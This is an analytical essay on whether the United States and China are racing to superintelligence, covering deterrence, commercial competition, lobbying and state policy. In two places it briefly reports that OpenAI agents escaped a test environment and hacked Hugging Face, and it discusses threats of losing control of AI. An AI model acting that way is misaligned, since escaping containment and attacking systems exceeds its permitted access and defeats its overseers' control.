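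Destroying the weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps could go wrong and nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could also make the attack harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random, or keeping missile submarines in large lakes, where an enemy's submarine hunters couldn't reach them. It could help protect its command systems from hacking by separating them more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

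Some countermeasures take a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine. Construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI produced decades of progress in a few years, a country that needed a decade to build a submarine might not keep up, though decoys and printed codes would take less time.

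Amodei raises a different problem, which is that an attacker might not have to defeat the deterrent. A country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without facing a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Its leaders might also be unwilling to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting more risk. A country fighting for its existence could therefore make a credible threat even if it was losing on the battlefield. This answers the worry about drones better than the one about propaganda. Fearon accepts that AI able to control minds would change everything, but considers such AI fanciful.

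Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They're right, but some of the limits Fearon describes apply however clever the attacker is. Intelligence can't supply information the attacker has no way to collect, or guarantee that an untested operation will work. Fearon's case is convincing for a lead of six to nine months at anything like the current pace of progress, but less so if the lead grows to the equivalent of several decades and the defender has no time to respond.

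Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Leaders who wrongly think their deterrent is about to fail may still race, or even strike first. Fearon's argument therefore weakens the policy case for racing more than it weakens the claim that rivalry causes the race.

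### How long a lead would last

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that dominance may depend more on how far a country's AI is ahead of its rivals' than on reaching a particular threshold first. If AI progresses through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

A lead that large would be hard to keep if rivals could steal the leader's models. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies in 2025 generally reached level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means they can stop the most serious operations of well-resourced states. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft was easy in 2024, and says someone could explain the most valuable ideas in a one-hour call. He concludes that the United States must lock down its laboratories before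 the theft happens.

Better security would help, but it has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that intense surveillance could deter talented researchers, and that gathering the work in a few secure places would make it easier to destroy. Theft wouldn't always eliminate a lead, because a thief would still need enough chips to run a stolen model and the skill to improve it.

China might also decide not to race for first place. Mueller suggests that its leaders could act as a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting to put it to better use. They would spy on American research but have little reason to disrupt it. Because they wouldn't expect second place to be fatal, American progress wouldn't frighten them into responding as states do in a security dilemma.

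### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind racing but argue that these same assumptions make racing a terrible idea. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, behave fairly rationally and care above all about survival. If both assumptions hold, an American race to superintelligence would have to overcome three dangers: war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

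The project could lead to war because it would threaten every rival's survival. If Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence would cancel their nuclear deterrent, they would have to act before it was finished. A cyberattack or a limited missile strike on data centres and chip factories might seem less risky to them than permanent subordination. They might avoid an all-out nuclear attack because it would invite their own destruction. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI competition in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict.

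They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and reject each of them:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide how close it was. But the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and foreign intelligence services would notice where the researchers went.
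- China might think that it could win without attacking. But that would require a very close race, which would leave the United States no time to spend on safety.

Spying further complicates the American position. The United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal American work on superintelligence, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Advocates of racing can make rivals' fear worse by describing what they hope to do with a lead. In an earlier essay, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of America's dominance after the Soviet collapse. Katzke and Futerman point out that this gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. Readers in those countries might reasonably take it as a plan for their permanent defeat, even if Amodei would want to limit American power.

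Even if the United States avoids a war, it still has to control the system it builds. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance that it would fail, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes failure both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its owner's army. To give a decisive advantage, the system would also have to pull far ahead of other advanced AI before anyone could catch up or intervene. That probably requires extremely rapid improvement, which would leave little time to test whether the methods that controlled the previous system still worked on the new one. A race would also shift money and people away from that research.

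Success could also be dangerous, because a weapon that could overpower foreign states would give the few people in charge of it power over everyone else in their own country. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with that power or how courts could enforce rulings against it. Even if the first people in charge meant well, a coup or a single corrupt official could turn the country into a dictatorship. Racing would make this more likely, because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret.

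Amodei puts democracies with advanced AI second on his list of possible abusers of AI, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He worries that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and strictly control autonomous weapons. These limits would help, but they would have to bind the people who controlled the most powerful weapon ever built, and a government in a hurry might set them aside.

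### What a defender of racing can deny

A defender of racing could avoid much of the trap by dropping the assumption that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. Without that advantage, rivals would have less reason to attack, and the system would be less able to overpower its owners, but the main reason to race would also disappear. The United States could still try to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman accept as a separate and less dangerous policy.

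The claim that racing would provoke an attack is easier to deny. Katzke and Futerman come close to assuming that China either understands superintelligence well enough to both race and attack, or too poorly to do either. But a government might think a decisive advantage only 10 percent likely, which could justify spending billions on AI but not attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues add that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that a strike might not stop the other side's programme.

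This defence weakens as the evidence grows, because rivals would find the threat much harder to dismiss if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war rather than let a rival gain ground. President Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Fighting over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also draw in both countries without anyone deciding to attack an AI project.

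Defenders of racing can't easily deny that losing control of superintelligence would be terrible, but they can deny that it is likely. Alignment might turn out to be manageable, or AI might do much of the safety research. They can also reply that a country well ahead could slow down near the end without being overtaken, though not if the race is close. China might also build superintelligence even if the United States held back, though American racing could speed China up, just as a new lab can speed up its rivals.

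The danger to democracy also has to be compared with the danger of a Chinese victory. American democracy survived the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a president can't use atomic bombs to watch citizens or replace a disobedient police force. A defender of racing can more plausibly say that American courts, elections and a free press give some chance of preventing tyranny, while a Chinese victory would begin with one-party rule. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that America would stay democratic after a race.

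Finally, a defender can deny that the two countries could agree to stop. Katzke and Futerman think each would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, so inspections would only have to be good enough to maintain that trust. Aschenbrenner finds this fanciful. Cold War arms treaties left both sides with thousands of weapons, so a country gained little by cheating, but it would gain far more by cheating on an AI treaty if a few months' lead were decisive. Katzke and Futerman reply that the necessary data centres would be easy to see. They concede that a secret project would be harder to spot if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed for training.

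## Commercial rivalry and lobbying about China

Even if the US and Chinese governments trusted each other enough to stop racing, American companies would still compete with one another for customers, investors and staff. Some observers think this competition explains most of the race, and that companies talk about China mainly to get what they want from their own government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies and "is being run against each other".

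### Revenue, investors and staff

In November 2026 Anthropic made the largest initial public offering in history. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company raised about $79.4 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Seven partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, had raised $75 billion in June.

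*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had delayed its share offering. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed too little interest. In December, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users.

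Governments spend far less on AI than private companies do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 at $1.8 billion, less than a fortieth of what Anthropic raised in one offering. The request may well have grown since, but even ten times as much would be small compared with private spending. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a forecast that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, or more than $750 billion. Chinese state funding is larger than the Pentagon's. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment, or about $140 billion, but that would be less than a fifth of the American forecast even if the bank spent it all in one year.

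A company that falls behind can lose sales within months. OpenAI insiders blame the company's flat revenue largely on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called AI "likely the most competitive industry in history", and said that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

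The same pressure pushes companies towards recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares in the United States) as making AI-driven AI research the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Zuckerberg argues that any lab will fall behind if it doesn't give self-improving AI a substantial share of its computing power. Both arguments would apply even if every competitor were American.

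Martin says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but none wants to lose customers by slowing down alone. Their commitments also make it harder to slow down. Anthropic has agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. The offering also made billionaires of many employees and early investors, who would lose money if a slowdown lowered the share price.

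Investors don't have complete control, though. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose, and its founders will jointly hold 50.1 percent of the general votes. New shareholders therefore can't vote out managers who give up profit for safety. But they can refuse to invest more, and OpenAI's fundraising shows how much that can harm a company.

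### How the China argument spread

According to the race narrative, the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence and one of them must win. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and investors used this narrative to serve a wide range of aims, from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article for Transformer, a publication on AI policy, sets out much of the evidence. This history can show who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but not what the government would have done if nobody had made it.

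American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public funding to match it. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018, Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data and warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Two defence contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, cited the Chinese threat when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

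People worried about catastrophe also spread the narrative. Transformer reports that a group of researchers and officials helped persuade the Biden administration to restrict chip exports in 2022. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, people in Washington came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, funded two of the research organisations that shaped this thinking. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

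Anthropic and Nvidia also have opposite plans for beating China, and each plan suits the company's own business. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips so that China falls behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

### China as an argument against regulation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in a 2023 essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. The next year his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the reason he gave was that it singled out models by size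 and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

OpenAI made more detailed requests that March, when the administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In its submission, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, used competition with China to support several different policies:

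- Washington should override state AI laws, because they burden American companies more than Chinese ones.
- American companies should be free to train on copyrighted material, because Chinese developers will probably use it anyway.
- The country should build more data centres and power plants, because China can marshal resources quickly.
- Federal agencies should adopt AI faster, because China has ambitious plans for AI in its own government and military.

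The argument about state laws is vaguer than the copyright argument, which at least identifies a specific disadvantage. Lehane counts 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, but most bills never become law, and many would hardly affect how fast a company could train a model. TechTarget reported that Google also asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier AI.

The final plan discouraged state regulation and called for faster construction and more government use of AI, much as OpenAI had asked. But Trump might have chosen these policies anyway. He had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, before Wang's advertisement appeared, and several of his AI advisers came from the same circle of investors and technology companies.

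Politicians in both parties also spoke of beating China, including the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Altman, who testified at the hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the hearing and argues that domestic regulation was sacrificed because of the arms-race framing.

The industry has also taken the argument to voters. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that raised more than $100 million. One of its network's advertisements for a Republican congressional candidate didn't explicitly mention AI, but praised the candidate's support for technology investment to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). An offshoot called Build American AI campaigns for federal rather than state regulation, according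 to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* cites a WIRED investigation that found the campaign paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg applies the argument to delays as short as a month, which he says "could add significant risk to American leadership". He also wants fewer restrictions on training data and continued export controls on chips. PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that the essay never mentions advertising, which brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter and pays for its computing power.

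### If China stopped tomorrow

Suppose every Chinese lab shut down tomorrow and everyone in Washington knew it. If China drives the race, American companies would then slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably wouldn't slow down if Chinese competition disappeared. Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing power, OpenAI would still need to impress investors before its share offering, and both would still compete with each other and Google. On the revised Artificial Analysis index, the three developers' best models are close together and the best Chinese model is far behind, so a customer who wants the most capable model and gives up on Claude will probably switch to GPT or Gemini. OpenAI's founders started the company to beat Google, at a time when no Chinese lab worried them.

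The companies' own statements support the other side. Amodei rules out a pause partly because of China. Zuckerberg accepts that if the American lead grew by more than a few months, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all supported a slowdown in September 2026. A few American companies could agree on one more easily if they didn't have to worry about China overtaking them. Chinese developers also compete on price, and many customers choose their cheaper open-weight models. Without this competition, American companies could charge more and might feel less hurried.

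If China stayed in the race but there were only one American company, that company's nearest rival would be six to nine months behind. It could spend several extra months on safety and still be ahead. At present, the leading American company could lose its lead by delaying two months. Most of the pressure on an American lab in any given month therefore comes from other American labs.

The commercial evidence is stronger than the statements, because it is easy to promise restraint in a situation that won't arise. So American companies probably wouldn't slow down much by themselves if China stopped. But the government could slow them down more easily, because the most popular argument against regulation would be gone. Amodei's proposal suggests that China isn't the only obstacle even now, since the first two of its three steps don't require China's consent. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move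 to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the steps: companies admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

### Whether the claims about China are true

A claim about China can be true even if companies profit from it. In the late 1950s, American defence contractors profited from fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist, but the Soviet Union did have a growing nuclear arsenal.

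If a company would warn that China was catching up whether or not it was true, the warning is hardly evidence. Better evidence comes from people with less to gain. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese models lag behind American ones but that nobody should dismiss Beijing's ambitions. Chan supports export controls and help with building data centres. At a hearing in April 2026, the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat", according to *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026). Politicians have their own reasons to sound tough on China, but senior Biden officials also told reporters in private that every move was meant to keep China from getting to AI first. Because they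 said this in private, they probably believed it, though industry may have helped convince them.

None of this shows whether China is racing to build superintelligence, which depends on what Chinese leaders and companies are doing. Even if it is, each policy still needs its own justification. For example, a strong Chinese model doesn't show that overriding California's laws would help America stay ahead.

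### The same charge against safety warnings

Chinese state media make a similar accusation about the companies' warnings of catastrophe. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the real motive was "maintaining market dominance". Amodei's essay had appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had also just made deals for computing power, including one worth $45 billion, and hadn't slowed its own work. One Chinese analyst suggested that the company could present any weakening in revenue growth as responsible leadership. David Sacks, a former White House AI official who shares few of Beijing's aims, also called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour.

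Part of this is plausible. A large company can spread the cost of audits and safety tests over billions of dollars in sales, while a small one may not be able to afford them. A limit on progress could also keep the current leaders, including Anthropic, ahead. Legislators could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to the largest developers, but a limit on progress could still protect the leaders' position.

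The charge is much weaker as an explanation of the warnings themselves. Amodei was working on AI safety ten years before the share offering. Another explanation for the essay's timing is that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment that summer and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that same week. AI stocks fell after the companies called for a slowdown, which a company about to sell shares would not want. Anthropic raised about $20 billion less than the reported target, though other bad news had also unsettled investors by then.

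Anthropic's S-1 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fear is a sales pitch. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down in the filing so that it would sound like a normal company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies routinely list every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

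OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune the company wouldn't rush to go public and gave safety concerns as a reason for delay. By December OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and investors were hesitating, so it also had a commercial reason to wait. Global Times has its own interest, because its article praises China's open-weight models, whose developers would have to slow down too if Amodei's proposal became a global agreement.

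## Whether Washington and Beijing are racing to superintelligence

American companies can race one another without their government racing China, and Chinese companies can do the same. If the governments themselves were racing, the effort would probably look something like the Manhattan Project, which suggests five signs to check:

1. The government declares superintelligence to be its goal.
2. It pays for a large part of the work.
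3. It directs the leading developers, deciding what they build and how fast.
4. It keeps the work secret.
5. It consistently denies its rival chips and other inputs.

One or two of these signs prove little, since governments fund and protect many technologies that they aren't rushing to finish. A government may also keep its project secret, as Roosevelt did, so silence about superintelligence is only weak evidence that nobody is racing.

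### The United States

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest call for a state-led race. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. The commission cannot start such a programme itself, so its report shows that the idea had serious supporters in Washington, but not that the government adopted it.

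The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, sought dominance in AI generally. It relied on private companies to build the technology and on the government to remove regulations that hindered them. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order that November, is closer to a national project, and the order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research by giving AI access to the Energy Department's data and supercomputers, which is far from building a superintelligence.

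On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), regulators had 60 days to define the new term, and the order was partly an attempt to bring state AI rules under federal oversight. The order is nearly the opposite of declaring superintelligence a goal, because if every existing AI system counts as Super Intelligence, the government already has it.

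The new name makes official language much less useful as evidence, because a joint statement on super intelligence may now be about chatbots. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the U.S. formulation", ChinaTechNews reported, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a dialogue between the two governments that also uses the term.

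Some people in China took the order more seriously. Mei Yang (2026), a Chinese analyst, wrote that the United States was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. If Chinese officials agree, a change in wording could make them feel less safe even if American labs do nothing differently.

Public spending doesn't suggest a state-led race either. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026) includes the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project among Washington's efforts to secure America's advantage. The White House promoted Stargate, but OpenAI and its commercial partners are supposed to pay for it.

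Of the signs of a race, state direction has changed the most. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models", which the White House created because it feared that Anthropic's Mythos could cause havoc in cybersecurity. Zhou adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pushed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle the government chooses.

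These are real powers over the companies, but the government has mostly used them to control what they release. Preapproval, if anything, slows them down. The Pentagon has also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would be surprising if the government were racing, since Anthropic is one of its three leading developers. Zhou sees a deep conflict within the American government over who should control AI, and that seems a better description than a race. Still, a president who wanted to race could use the same powers to speed up the labs.

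There is little sign of wartime secrecy. American developers keep their methods and some of their strongest models private, as companies do, but they sell access to most of what they build. METR was able to publish an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a figure that would be closely guarded in a secret weapons programme. Rendall and colleagues also find nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

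US policy on chip exports has been inconsistent, as if Washington wanted both to stay ahead of China and to sell chips. Despite the export controls, Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues rightly take this and earlier loosening as evidence that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that believed a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to close that lead. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad moved policy back towards denying China access to them.

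If an American company built superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have to assume that the American government could take control of it, whoever had paid for it. A purely commercial American race could therefore provoke a Chinese response as easily as a state-led one.

### China

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to spread AI through the economy. *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three ways China leads global AI governance"), a *People's Daily* article by Chen Zhimin (2026), lists what the government wants to achieve by 2030: breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, but also better industrial datasets, greener computing and open-source models that small businesses can afford. Most of this ambitious industrial policy would make sense even if superintelligence were impossible.

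China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that when Beijing used the same Chinese term in 2017, readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. Qian thinks it must now mean something more, because the new plan mentions general-purpose large models separately. But the term doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 still puts concrete uses first. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will change everything.

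Official newspapers have also printed doubts about the goal. In a November 5 *Guangming Daily* essay, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), Fan Yaolin (2026) argued that society needs an AGI it can govern, not one with unlimited abilities. Fan, who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, rejects building AGI first and adding guardrails afterwards, because a capable system might get round them. One essay doesn't establish what government policy is, but a state trying to mobilise the country to race to superintelligence would probably publish more favourable views of it.

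On public funding, China comes closer to a state-led race. The state supports AI companies and also runs major laboratories of its own. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou find that the top state-funded institutes are exploring a different route to AGI, in which AI learns by interacting with real environments. Local governments pay for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. Qian suspects that officials support this work mainly because of China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce, though the scientists who receive the money may have larger ambitions.

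Qian finds that ideas about AGI in China mostly move from scientists to the government. State-backed labs justify AGI research by presenting it as part of the government's AI Plus initiative. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Parts of the new Five-Year Plan closely resemble what leading scientists had already said in speeches. The situation looks a little like the United States in 1939, when a few physicists were trying to interest the president in the atomic bomb, and nothing like the Manhattan Project of 1943. AGI research could still become a state project if the scientists persuade the government.

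The best evidence against a secret Chinese race is that Chinese companies publish the weights of so many of their models. Zhou notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were all open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. If the Chinese government thought these models were steps towards a decisive weapon, it would have good reason to stop their publication.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* describes a Beijing AI laboratory run by a major general in the People's Liberation Army. Most of its employees don't seem to name their employer on recruitment sites, which suggests that some of the work is sensitive. But every large military has sensitive AI projects, and a lab that hires people to connect brains to computers isn't necessarily trying to build superintelligence.

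China can't deny the United States advanced chips, but it controls much of the supply of minerals that go into them. *China's AI Strategy* mentions recent Chinese restrictions on mineral exports in its introduction to Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar. Di expects China to gain more by selling cheap AI to the world, and compares the American pursuit of superhuman AI to a quest for divine enlightenment. Restricting minerals while giving away models fits a trade conflict better than a race to superintelligence.

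| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Declared goal | Dominance in AI; "Super Intelligence" is only a new name for AI | Spread AI through the economy and "explore" paths to AGI |
| Large public funding | Small beside private spending | Substantial, but spread over many aims |
| State direction | Growing control over releases | Strong on applications, looser on AGI research |
| Secrecy | Mostly ordinary commercial secrecy | Leading labs publish models; some military work is hidden |
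| Denial of inputs | Chip controls, loosened and tightened | Some limits on minerals |

Neither country clearly shows more than one or two of the five signs. As of December 2026, neither government is leading a race to superintelligence.

### What Chinese developers say and do about self-improvement

Governments could still be lagging behind their own companies. The American labs mostly expect recursive self-improvement to come from AI that writes code. Many Chinese scientists and company leaders describe a slower process. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, imagines an AI brain with hands and feet that predicts what will happen, acts, and learns from the result. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI can't improve itself indefinitely from a fixed stock of data, which contains only what people have already expressed. To go beyond that, AI would need new experience of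 the physical world.

If they are right, self-improvement will take much longer than American executives expect, because robots have to move around in real time. China would also have an advantage, since it has so many factories where it can build and use them. But Qian points out that this theory is convenient for a country short of chips. Chinese developers can't easily win a contest that depends on computing power, so they have a reason to believe that progress depends on something else. The American labs' theory is just as convenient for them, since they have plenty of chips and fewer factories.

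In practice, the Chinese labs' approach is more like the American one. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published work on a system that feeds records of its own tool use back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither lab called its work recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating coding is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI.

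By November Chinese developers were using the term openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says that China focuses on using AI for practical problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence.

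Someone who expects AGI, meaning AI about as good as a skilled worker, will want a lot of it but can tolerate coming second. Only someone who expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has much reason to fear that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. Chinese companies could therefore work hard on AI that can improve itself without seeing themselves as part of a winner-takes-all race, although they might still set off an intelligence explosion they hadn't planned for.

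Some Chinese scientists want limits on this work. *Guangming Online* reported that Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four rules for AI agents at a conference on November 20. For example, an AI could improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and could plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals. Fang wants people to supervise self-improvement rather than ban it, which is roughly what the American labs say they want.

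### The *Qiushi* article

Four days before Fang spoke, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published one of the strongest official Chinese warnings about AI so far. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), which appeared under the name Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country could manage such risks alone.

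The warning is one sentence in a long article, after a discussion of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The phrase for "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But Qing Yuan connects it to unexpected goals and human survival, so the passage is hard to read as being about rapid growth in the AI industry.

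Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the article's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article could also be read as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a policy change. The journal's website repeated the warning on November 27, so it was evidently not an editor's mistake.

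Chinese party media had discussed superintelligence and loss of control before. In January, *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (2026). Zhong wrote that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real danger. Zhong blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

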